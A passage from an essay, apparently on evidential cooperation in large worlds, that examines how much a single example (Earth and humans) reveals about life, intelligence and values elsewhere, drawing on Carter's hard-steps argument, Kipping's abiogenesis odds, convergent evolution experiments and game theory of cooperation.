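The same thing happens in the calculation above if observers could not exist without the trait. Language may be an example, since it is hard to see how creatures without it could do science. Let p now be the share of inhabited planets on which some species evolves language. The probability that we find language on our own planet is 1 whatever p is, so multiplying by it leaves the average estimate at 1/2 and the 95 per cent interval at 0.025 to 0.975.

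Many values probably fall between these cases. Concern for strangers may not be necessary for science, but it could help a society grow large enough to have scientists. Civilisations with this concern might be, say, ten times as likely to produce people who ask how common it is. In that case, if a share p of civilisations have it, the probability that those who ask live in one of them is 10p / (10p + 1 − p), which is above 0.9 when p is one half. With a uniform prior on p, observing the concern in our own civilisation raises the average estimate of p from 0.5 to about 0.56. The estimate would rise to 0.67 if the concern had no effect on who asks.

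This is less of a problem for ECL than for the search for extraterrestrial life. If a civilisation needs a certain trait to think of cooperating with distant strangers, all cooperators have that trait, however rare it is among civilisations. Someone who only wants to know about other cooperators can also treat humans as one draw from that group, but one draw gives the same interval as the first calculation, from 0.16 to 0.99.

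### Choosing the traits after looking

Another problem is that people drew up the list of traits after looking at humans. *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?* (Cowie, 2025) shows why this matters. It points out that Earth has shoelaces as well as life, so anyone who argues that life is probably common because Earth is probably a typical planet would have to say the same of shoelaces.

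The one-observation calculation has the same defect, since it gives shoelaces an average share of 2/3. It can't be right for every trait. Suppose there are ten possible systems of inheritance, and each society uses exactly one. Their average shares must add up to 1, so they can't all start at 1/2. If we treat the ten alike, each starts at 1/10, and after one observation the system that humans use has an average share of only 2/11, or about 18 per cent. So the more precisely we describe what humans do, the less reason we have to expect it elsewhere.

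A Bayesian might answer that evidence has the same weight no matter when someone thinks of the question. This is true if they use the probability they would have given the trait before knowing anything about humans, but nobody recorded such probabilities. Anyone who had tried to list possible customs in advance would have included many that hardly anybody practises, and would have had to give most of them a very low probability. Instead, we notice a custom because humans have it, and then assume it had an even chance to begin with.

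Cowie allows that the absurd inferences from one example tend to be very precise ones. It is absurd to expect other planets to have an ocean of exactly the same volume as one of ours, but not to expect that many of them formed a crust or an ocean. If the same is true of values, one example is a better guide to whether civilisations have some concern for fairness than to what they think fairness requires.

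### Carter's argument from timing

Researchers have studied the limits of a single example most carefully for the origin of life. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest undisputed microfossils are almost 3.5 billion years old. Contested evidence suggests that life began several hundred million years earlier. Carl Sagan thought that life could not be very hard to start if it appeared so soon.

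Sagan's inference from life's early start on Earth to its being likely elsewhere has some force. In Cowie's example, someone enters a weekly lottery without knowing how many other people have tickets, and wins in the first week. This is more likely if there are few tickets, so the early win is evidence that the lottery is small. But humans could find that life started early on their planet even if life rarely starts at all. Scientific American's *Maybe Life in the Cosmos Is Rare After All* argues that if life had not started quickly, humans would not have evolved before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

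The objection goes back to Carter, who noticed an odd coincidence. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. Evolution depends on the complexity of living systems and the Sun's lifetime on the physics of stars, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be within a factor of about two of each other.

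Carter considers how long evolution usually needs to produce a civilisation. If it usually needs much less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared far earlier. If it usually needs about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. But if it usually needs far longer, the few civilisations that exist are those where evolution went unusually fast, and there is no reason to expect them to have appeared long before their star's time ran out. Carter therefore concludes that civilisations are probably very rare.

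If evolution must pass through one very improbable step, the cases that succeed within the available time are spread evenly over it and succeed, on average, halfway through. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) shows that with n such steps, they succeed on average after n/(n + 1) of the time. Biologists disagree about whether there were any such steps and what they were.

If Carter is right, an early start for life means much less than Sagan thought. If intelligence nearly always takes about four billion years to evolve once life exists, then life began early on almost every planet with intelligent observers, even if it hardly ever begins at all. Cowie compares Sagan's inference to surveying lottery players on Millionaire's Row, where only winners can afford a house, and concluding that winning is easy because everyone surveyed has won.

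Cowie thinks Carter's argument is also open to doubt. Most stars are red dwarfs, which burn for much longer than the Sun, so life on their planets might have much longer to evolve intelligence. The assumption that intelligence usually takes four billion years to evolve also generalises from one case.

### How much an early start counts for

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence the early start provides. In their model, life has a constant chance λ of starting per billion years once a planet is habitable. Let Δt₁ be the time that had passed by the earliest sign of life, and let Δt₂ be the longest that life could have taken to start and still leave enough time for observers to evolve. Given that observers exist, the probability that life began as early as it did is

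(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)).

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, it is close to Δt₁/Δt₂, because an origin is about equally likely at any point in the time allowed. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of about Δt₂/Δt₁. Statisticians call this a Bayes factor, and by a common convention it must exceed 10 to count as strong evidence.

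This is also why the timing of life's origin can be informative when its existence is not. Observers could not have found their own planet lifeless, but they might have found that life started late, provided it left them enough time to evolve. The later life could have started, the more informative an early start is. If evolution needs at least 1 billion years to produce observers, Spiegel and Turner put Δt₂ at 3 billion years and Δt₁ at 0.2 billion, which gives a factor of 15. If it needs at least 3.1 billion years, and the first signs of life are later, Δt₂ is 0.9 billion years and Δt₁ is 0.8 billion, so the factor is only 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

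A Bayes factor still has to be combined with a prior, and here the choice of prior largely determines the answer. Spiegel and Turner tried three, each allowing λ to be anything from very low up to 1,000 per billion years. One treats all rates as equally likely, which puts about 99.9 per cent of the probability on rates above one per billion years before any evidence is considered. Another treats all average waiting times from a million to a trillion years as equally likely, which puts about 99.9 per cent on rates below one per billion years. With the 15-to-1 dates, the conclusion under either prior barely changes. They prefer the third, which gives each power of ten the same probability. It leaves a 12 per cent chance that the rate is below one per billion years, and more if still lower rates are possible.

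Lineweaver and Davis concluded in 2002 that life is fairly likely to start on planets like Earth, but Spiegel and Turner found that this conclusion came mainly from an implicit prior. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had also found that life's early start on Earth is some evidence that life is common, but that it could still have begun only once in the history of the universe.

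### Kipping's odds

The astronomer David Kipping wanted results that people with different priors could accept. His *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) uses one unknown rate for the origin of life and another for the evolution of intelligence. It then compares two extremes, one in which life starts almost at once and one in which it hardly ever does.

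Let T be the total time for which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the time before the earliest sign of life. Assume that intelligence is very slow to evolve.

If life starts almost at once, it will certainly have begun by time t. Intelligence could then have taken any length of time up to T, with every length equally likely. We know only that life began in the first t years, so we know how long intelligence took only to within a span of t years. The probability of what we observe is therefore t/T.

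If life is very slow to start as well, any pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2, and the pairs that fit the record fill a square with an area of t². The probability is therefore 2t²/T². Dividing the first probability by the second gives

T / 2t

as the odds in favour of a fast start. (The formula is different if t is large enough for the square to stick out of the triangle.) If intelligence evolves faster than assumed, the odds only go up, so this is a minimum.

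*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) repeats the calculation with a new estimate that the last universal common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago. Life must have started before then, so it took at most about 0.2 billion years to appear after Earth became habitable. The probability of the observed dates is about 3.8 per cent if life starts fast and 0.3 per cent if it starts slowly, which gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of a fast start.

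| Calculation | Evidence or assumption | Odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and Turner, conservative | Life took up to 0.8 of an allowed 0.9 billion years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Spiegel and Turner, optimistic | Life took up to 0.2 of an allowed 3 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Kipping (2020) | Microfossils almost 3.5 billion years old | 2.8 to 1 |
| Kipping (2025) | Fossil microbial structures 3.7 billion years old | 3.8 to 1 |
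| Kipping (2020) and Kipping (2025) | Disputed carbon traces 4.1 billion years old | 8.7 to 1 |
| Kipping (2025) | LUCA 4.2 billion years ago | 13 to 1 |

The last result does not depend much on how long Earth will remain habitable. Kipping's main figure assumes another 0.9 billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) gives an upper estimate of 1.8 billion, which would make the odds about 15 to 1, and the odds are at least 11 to 1 for any lifetime. Even if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago, the odds would still be at least 10 to 1. The odds do depend on the date for LUCA, which Kipping warns may not stand up to scrutiny.

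Kipping disagrees with Spiegel and Turner less than their conclusions suggest. In both analyses, an early date for life multiplies the odds that life starts fast by roughly 10 to 15. A factor of 13 would take someone who is undecided between Kipping's two extremes to about 93 per cent confidence that life starts fast, but someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 against would still be at about 77 to 1 against. Nobody knows which starting point is reasonable, because nobody knows how life began. Cowie mentions estimates that put the chance of simple life assembling at random at one in ten to the power of hundreds or thousands. Chemistry may well offer an easier route, but if those estimates were even close to right, a factor of 13 would make no practical difference.

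The odds also apply only to places like the early Earth. Kipping said his 2020 result was about what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and in 2025 he said that conditions like the early Earth's could be very rare. The evidence on intelligence is weaker and points the other way, with odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

The origin of life is a relatively favourable case because it is a single kind of event, geologists can roughly date it, and astronomers can estimate the deadline. We have nothing comparable for values. Even if concern for strangers appeared early in human history, that would not show that it comes easily, because nobody knows how much time was available for it to appear.

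### What would enlarge the sample

We would learn much more about the biology from a second, independent origin of life. Observers must find life on their own planet, but they need not find it on Mars or find that it started twice on Earth. Such a discovery would therefore escape the selection effect, and Spiegel and Turner calculate that it would make it much less probable that life arises only very rarely. The new organisms would have to be unrelated to us, since microbes carried between planets on a meteorite would share our origin. Descendants of another origin might be living unnoticed among Earth's microbes, according to Scientific American.

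Even a second form of life would leave much about life's origin unknown. Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* points out that it might not show how long life takes to start, or whether life needs the interacting cycles of a whole planet rather than one suitable pond. But biologists could at least check whether the second form stores its hereditary information digitally, as Mariscal's argument predicts, and which other features of Earth's organisms are particular to Earth.

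Finding microbes elsewhere would reveal almost nothing about values, because microbes do not hold grudges or make promises. Learning about values would require finding social animals or, preferably, another civilisation. Even one more civilisation would not settle much. If it were picked at random and shared the trait in the first calculation, the average estimate would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.99. If it lacked the trait, the estimate would fall back to 1/2, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.91. Until someone finds another civilisation, the closest thing to a larger sample is Earth's history, in which lineages have sometimes evolved the same trait independently.

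## Would evolution elsewhere produce similar minds?

Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence. Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes, although dolphins descend from land mammals. If minds like ours had evolved independently several times, we would have some reason to expect them on other planets.

ECL doesn't require intelligence to be common, because a very large universe would contain other reasoners even if it were rare. But humans can predict what those reasoners want only if their minds are somewhat like ours. Whether they are depends on how many ways intelligence can evolve and how much the resulting minds differ.

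### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens*" would evolve, even in a million replays.

Gould suspected that the origin of life was a chemical necessity, and that contingency became important later, once organisms had a complicated history. One of his examples of contingency is the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell that makes up all animals and plants. Some of its parts descend from simpler cells that came to live inside other cells. Every brain depends on this arrangement, which began because of some immediate advantage that had nothing to do with brains.

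Gould also considered the Ediacaran organisms, flat, quilted creatures that lived shortly before most modern groups of animals appeared. According to one hypothesis, which he found exciting but unproven, they evolved large bodies separately from modern animals and had no complex internal organs. He doubted that any animal would have become self-conscious if the Ediacaran organisms had survived and the ancestors of modern animals had died out.

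Mass extinctions make prediction harder still. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, fared relatively well in the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, perhaps because they can lie dormant. They had evolved dormancy to cope with seasonal shortages of nutrients. A biologist studying them beforehand would have had no reason to single them out as likely survivors.

In *Evolution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) takes the opposite view, that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". He thinks that few biological designs work, so lineages with different histories keep arriving at the same ones. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Some other Triassic reptiles looked so much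 like dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook them for dinosaurs.

Conway Morris also argues that nervous systems were likely to evolve because most of their components already existed. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells, can be 80 times as concentrated in the growing tips of bamboo as in a rat's brain. Single-celled organisms, including bacteria, separately evolved counterparts to the sodium channels that nerves use to transmit impulses.

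This is good evidence that nerves could evolve easily in organisms that already had these components. But Gould asked about restarting evolution from a much earlier point, and life on another planet may have entirely different components. Conway Morris would have to show that those components would also lead to something like a nervous system.

The word "contingency" causes some of the confusion. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould sometimes imagined replaying history from identical conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. Life on other planets starts from different conditions, so evolution should be less likely to repeat itself there than in an experiment that begins with identical organisms.

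### Replaying evolution with bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later.

After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. They have acquired mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely the same change to the DNA. Half evolved much higher mutation rates.

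The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to feed on it, and their numbers rose several-fold. None of the other eleven populations has done the same.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for how this population evolved the ability to use citrate. The first was that it took only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. The second was that it also required earlier mutations that this population had accumulated by chance. If so, later members of the population should have been more likely to evolve the ability than earlier ones.

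Researchers revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Citrate users appeared only in populations founded with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. By then, some mutation had apparently made citrate use easier to evolve.

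*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helps explain why the bacteria took so long to evolve citrate use. The study found that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial at the start, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading so fast that rare citrate users could not compete. These mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, when big improvements had stopped spreading and weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

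Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that history was decisive. They describe experiments with another strain of *E. coli*, in which citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. When glucose was also present and transfers were weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. Minnich and Hovde attribute the long wait in Lenski's experiment to a broken gene in his strain, which stops cells from recovering a by-product that they expel in exchange for citrate. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had used the other strain.

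These experiments show that strong, steady selection can make a seemingly rare outcome routine. But the outcome still depends on a strain's history if a small deletion in its DNA means it needs fifteen years when another strain needs weeks. The deletion also does not explain why later samples of the same strain succeeded where earlier ones failed.

Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was real but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes can too, by picking up the genes from other bacteria. So even if a particular population never evolves the ability, some microbe will.

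The same could be true of intelligence. If many species on a planet could become intelligent, it may be almost certain that one of them will, but we still wouldn't know which. Intelligent descendants of solitary hunters might want very different things from those of herd animals, so even if Conway Morris is right that intelligence is inevitable, we might not be able to predict its values.

### Does a different past matter?

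Other experiments have tested whether populations with different histories become alike when they face the same conditions. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and grew all 36 on another sugar, maltose. At first, the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, the differences had largely disappeared.

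Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments across 17 species. Populations under the same conditions usually reached similar fitness, but their other traits differed more, and their genes differed most. Populations also converged less under selection if they had evolved apart for longer or in more different environments.

The trend is discouraging for predictions about other planets, whose organisms share no history with ours. It also suggests that we have more reason to expect distant organisms to be good at surviving where they live than to expect them to survive by any particular means, such as having a particular desire.

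Comparisons between wild species agree with the experiments. On the large islands of the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico), *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same set of forms. For example, species that live on thin twigs have short legs, while those that run on broad trunks near the ground have long ones. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Jonathan Losos, who studied these lizards for many years, describes their separately evolved legs and tails as a natural replay experiment. In field experiments, lizards that had to use narrow perches also evolved shorter limbs.

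But all these species began as *Anolis* lizards. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, had much less in common to begin with. Both get grubs out of wood, but they do it with the different body parts they inherited. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and reaches in with a long tongue, whereas an aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and reaches in with a long, thin finger.

Blount and colleagues use New Zealand as an example against the claim that life on Earth-like planets would closely resemble life here. The islands had no native land mammals except bats. Their animals included moas, kiwis, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. These animals did not come to look much like the missing mammals, as they should have if ecological opportunities determined what evolves.

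### What lists of innovations can show

One could try to answer the question by counting how many innovations evolved more than once. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, compared 23 innovations that biologists usually consider unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly. The first group includes the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. The second includes eyes, ears, venom injection and multicellular bodies.

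Most of the supposedly unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. Vermeij suspects that some ancient innovations only look unique because other lineages that had them died out without leaving a trace. Suppose an innovation evolved five times, and each lineage had a one-in-five chance of leaving recognisable evidence. If at least one lineage left such evidence, there is a 61 per cent chance that only one did, and biologists would then call the innovation unique.

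Conway Morris makes a similar point about the eukaryotic cell. Biologists think the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, entered another cell only once. He replies that this could have happened in separate lineages that grew so alike that nobody can now tell them apart. The amoeba *Paulinella* also acquired a photosynthetic bacterium independently of the ancestors of plants, so at least one kind of merger that Gould attributed to luck has happened more than once.

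Vermeij's lists do not show that 55 out of 78 innovations, or 71 per cent, would evolve again. He did not pick the innovations at random from all those that could have evolved, and the lists leave out failures. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, as Blount and colleagues note, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. One could also compile a long list of animals with no counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the human lineage.

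Vermeij thinks even language is so useful that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. Lost evidence of other cases is less likely to explain why language seems unique, because human language is far younger than the other unique innovations he considers. The case that it would evolve again has to rest on what other animals can do.

### Clever animals

The last common ancestor of apes and crows lived more than 300 million years ago. In *The Mentality of Crows* (2004), Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argue that apes and corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, separately evolved similar abilities to reason about causes and plan ahead, even though their brains are organised very differently.

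The best-known example is a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002) that she bent straight wire into a hook in nine of ten trials and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later saw wild New Caledonian crows bending twigs while making tools, so Betty may have been adapting an existing habit more than inventing something new.

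Corvids can also be clever in dealing with each other. In an earlier experiment, Emery and Clayton let scrub jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched. Among the jays that had been watched, only those that had stolen food themselves later moved what they had hidden. They may expect other jays to steal, but they could also be following a simpler rule.

Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, are a more demanding test. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Octopuses can open containers and find their way through mazes, and some in Indonesia carry coconut shells across the sea floor and later shelter inside them.

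Apes, corvids and octopuses are good evidence that problem-solving can evolve from quite different starting points, but weaker evidence about what problem-solvers want. Apes and many corvids live in groups and keep track of particular individuals, while most octopuses live alone and die within a few years. Oesterheld expects grudges only in social animals with good memories, so his argument gives no reason to expect them in octopuses, even if octopuses are as clever as crows.

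### Why language arose only once

No other living animal is known to have anything like human language, in which speakers combine words into an unlimited range of messages. No other species has built technology like ours through cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last until nobody could invent the result alone.

Some ingredients of cumulative culture are more common than cumulative culture itself. Chimpanzees in different places use tools in different ways, and songbirds learn their songs from other birds. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges et al., 2024) describes a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps. No bee solved it without help, but some learned how by watching a trained bee. This is much less than cumulative culture, since the bees did not improve the technique.

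Language and cumulative culture may be rare because they require several conditions at once. An octopus has eight dexterous arms but hardly any chance to learn from its parents. Dolphins learn from each other and live for decades, but they have no hands and can't light fires under water. These explanations are easy to produce after the fact, and nobody has shown that a social octopus or a dolphin with hands would have developed a civilisation.

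We can infer little about how often language evolves from the fact that only one species has it today. Suppose a planet with large-brained animals produces a speaking species once every 50 million years on average. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so the chance that a second would have appeared in that time is about 0.6 per cent. We should therefore expect to be the only speaking species at this rate, and also if language evolved a thousand times less often. Humans may also have made it less likely that a second speaking species would evolve by occupying most of the land.

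The long period without language is more informative, but the estimate depends mostly on when we start counting. At one origin per 50 million years, there is only a 0.25 per cent chance that none would occur in 300 million years, so language looks slow to evolve if we count from the first land vertebrates. But most of those animals had small brains. If conditions have been suitable for only the last 50 million years, the chance of no earlier origin is 37 per cent, which is unremarkable. We don't know enough about what language requires to choose the right starting point.

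### Earth's cases are not separate draws

Even traits that evolved many times on Earth don't provide the independent evidence that observations from many planets would. Crows, apes and octopuses all inherited neurons and much of the chemistry that makes them work, and they evolved under the same gravity and atmosphere. The N = 1 problem applies here too, since these cases may be late variations within a single experiment.

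A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much difference this can make. If n cases all have correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, crows, apes and octopuses count as 1.5 cases, and 55 repeated innovations would count as slightly less than 2. However many more we found, the total would never exceed 2. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it must differ between traits. But finding more examples on Earth cannot remove the uncertainty about what they share.

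Blount and colleagues report that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, and that when they do, they more often use the same genes. This is what one would expect if shared ancestry makes convergence easier. Evolution may therefore be repeatable within a group because of something that happened by chance to the group's ancestor.

Some convergence extends to the molecular level. Insects detect smells with proteins that have the same seven-part structure as the proteins other animals use for smell and vision, but that evolved separately. Conway Morris uses this to argue that animals return to the same molecular solution for sensing the world, but he limits the claim to animals on Earth.

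Sharing a planet can also hide convergence. A species that already occupies a way of life may prevent others from evolving into it, but it could not block species on another planet. Earth's history could therefore make some traits look more repeatable than they are and others look less repeatable than they are.

### Were there hard steps?

Gould noted that self-consciousness took about half the time available before the Sun destroys Earth to evolve. If the step to eukaryotic cells had taken twelve billion years instead of two, he wrote, Earth would have been destroyed before anything more complex evolved. Carter's timing argument, which relies on very improbable events called hard steps, leads to a similar conclusion.

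Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and a planet is habitable for a time T. The chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed before their time runs out, the share that has already succeeded by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ,

which gives Carter's average of n/(n + 1) of the available time. The steps are also evenly spaced on average, T/(n + 1) apart, even if one of them is a thousand times harder than another. This sounds odd, but a planet that succeeds at all must have completed the hardest step unusually quickly.

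Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years. If it stays habitable for another 0.9 billion, as Kipping assumes, we arrived at the average time expected if evolving observers like us takes about five steps. If it stays habitable for another 1.8 billion, we arrived at the average time for between two and three steps. But one arrival time is weak evidence about the number of steps. With 0.9 billion years left, our arrival time is only 2.4 times as probable with five steps as with one.

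Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may have been no hard steps, meaning unlikely accidents that delayed the evolution of intelligence. They propose that changes in the environment set the pace. For instance, large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little. On this view, humans appeared reasonably soon after conditions allowed.

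One proposal is that some crucial innovations seem to have happened only once because other lineages that made them died out without leaving evidence, or because successful species kept out later competitors. Both explanations are plausible, and the first is close to Vermeij's. Biologists could test the proposal by looking for traces of repeated origins, and by finding out what each innovation required and when Earth first met those requirements.

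Their account may answer Gould's question of why complex cells took so long to appear. It does less to explain Carter's coincidence, because if oxygen took about four billion years to build up, we still don't know why that is close to the Sun's lifetime. But a match within a factor of two or so is not very surprising, and Carter's alternative depends on several events being improbable, which nobody has shown for any of them.

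If Mills and colleagues are right, there may be far more civilisations than Carter thought, but they won't necessarily be more like ours. Even if the evolutionary steps to intelligence are easy, they could lead to many kinds of mind. If some steps are hard, every intelligent lineage might have to go through the same few developments, or lineages on different planets might get past them through different lucky events. We can't tell which of these is true from the timing of evolution on Earth.

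### What evolutionary theory can predict

Some biologists reason from natural selection itself instead of counting cases. In *Darwin's aliens* (2019), Levin, Scott and colleagues argue that selection is the only known process that produces organisms whose parts seem designed for a purpose, so complex extraterrestrials must have evolved by it too. They trace the growth of complexity on Earth to a few major transitions, in which units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, genes joined into genomes, and single cells into bodies.

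Such transitions are fragile because a part may do better by reproducing at the expense of the whole, as a cancer cell does. They succeed only if something aligns the parts' interests. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells are nearly identical genetically, and a cell that helps the body also helps copies of its own genes. Levin and colleagues therefore expect complex extraterrestrials to consist of parts within parts, with some means of suppressing conflict at each level, though they do not claim to know specific features such as whether they have legs or eyes.

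The prediction is about cooperation inside an organism, so we can infer little from it about how the organism treats others. A tiger's cells cooperate about as well as a sheep's, even though the tiger kills other animals for food.

In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that animals anywhere will have to find energy, avoid being eaten and respond to what other animals do, and that similar problems will often lead to similar behaviour. He expects species with advanced technology to be social and to have some form of language, because one individual could not accumulate enough knowledge alone.

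Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on reasoners who know enough cosmology and decision theory to cooperate with distant strangers. Solitary, short-lived creatures like octopuses may be common among intelligent animals, but they are probably rare among these reasoners. So nearly all evolved cooperators may descend from animals that learned from each other. If so, those animals probably also had to deal with rivals and cheats, which would have shaped some of their descendants' desires.

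How much more we can predict depends on how many solutions each problem has. Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, points out that if every form of life must solve certain problems, and there are only a few ways to solve them, then some outcomes must recur. We don't know that social life has only a few solutions, and Earth suggests that it has many. Honeybees, wolves and humans all live in groups and limit conflict within them, but their groups differ. Honeybee workers raise a queen's offspring and seldom have their own, wolf packs usually consist of parents and their young, and humans often cooperate with people they are not related to.

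## Would similar minds share morals and institutions?

Animals that live in groups share some problems whatever their ancestry. They compete with relatives for food, can exploit each other's help, and risk injury when they fight. If these problems have only a few workable solutions, social species on different planets may come to value some of the same things.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that human morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory to identify seven: helping kin, loyalty to one's group, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and respect for property. Although the theory is about humans, nothing in the game theory it uses is specific to them.

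### Why selection favours some kinds of cooperation

Helping relatives is the simplest case. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because they often carry copies of the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that such a gene spreads when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely related they are. Full siblings in most animals have an r of 1/2, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Biologists call this process kin selection.

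Animals also help others they are not related to. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that this can evolve if the same individuals meet repeatedly and can withhold help from those who do not return it. Suppose helping costs c and gives the other animal b, and after each meeting there is a probability w that the two will meet again. If the partner helps until someone fails to help it, an animal that always helps can expect (b − c) / (1 − w) in total. An animal that never helps gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better when

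w > c / b.

If an animal gains three times as much from being helped as it loses by helping, helping can be worthwhile when the two animals have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of a similar repeated game. The winning program, "tit for tat", cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

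The argument for reciprocity applies to any species with long-lived members who recognise each other. But reciprocity gives such animals a reason to be good to partners they will meet again, and w, the probability of meeting again, is zero for civilisations that can never meet. So reciprocity could be common throughout the universe without making anyone care about distant strangers.

Punishment matters more in large groups, where it is hard to keep track of partners. If each member gains c by not contributing, a penalty larger than c makes contributing the better choice. But punishers usually lose something too, so someone must have a reason to punish. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the economist Herbert Gintis points out that people often punish rule-breakers even when they lose by it and can expect nothing in return. He suggests that lethal weapons made this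 possible in our ancestors. Once any man could kill another who was asleep, physically dominant males could no longer rule by strength alone, and groups could punish offenders with little loss to themselves.

If Gintis is right, the human form of punishment depended on hands, hunting and weapons, which other social species might lack. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishing people who don't conform can stabilise almost any behaviour, even a useless or harmful one. Punishment therefore explains why a group would have rules much better than which rules it would have, which limits its use for predicting values.

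Even rules that settle conflicts can have more than one stable form. Suppose two animals want a territory worth V, and a fight would cost the loser C, which is more than V. If every owner fights for its territory, an intruder with an even chance of winning can expect (V − C)/2, which is negative, so it should leave. "The owner keeps it" is therefore a stable rule, but so is "the intruder takes it", as long as all owners give way. The calculation alone doesn't show which rule to expect, but Curry and colleagues report that recognition of prior possession is widespread in nature, which suggests that the first is more common.

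### Minsky's argument from simplicity

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave a different reason to expect similar minds: all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. To use these efficiently, he argued, they need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to divide hard problems into easier ones. He concluded that we could converse with extraterrestrials, provided they wanted to cooperate.

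Minsky adds that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible computer programs, beginning with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concludes that any mind that evolves by trying simple processes first will discover the same arithmetic as ours. Nobody can invent a version that leaves out the number 4, because if 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so on until only the numbers' names have changed.

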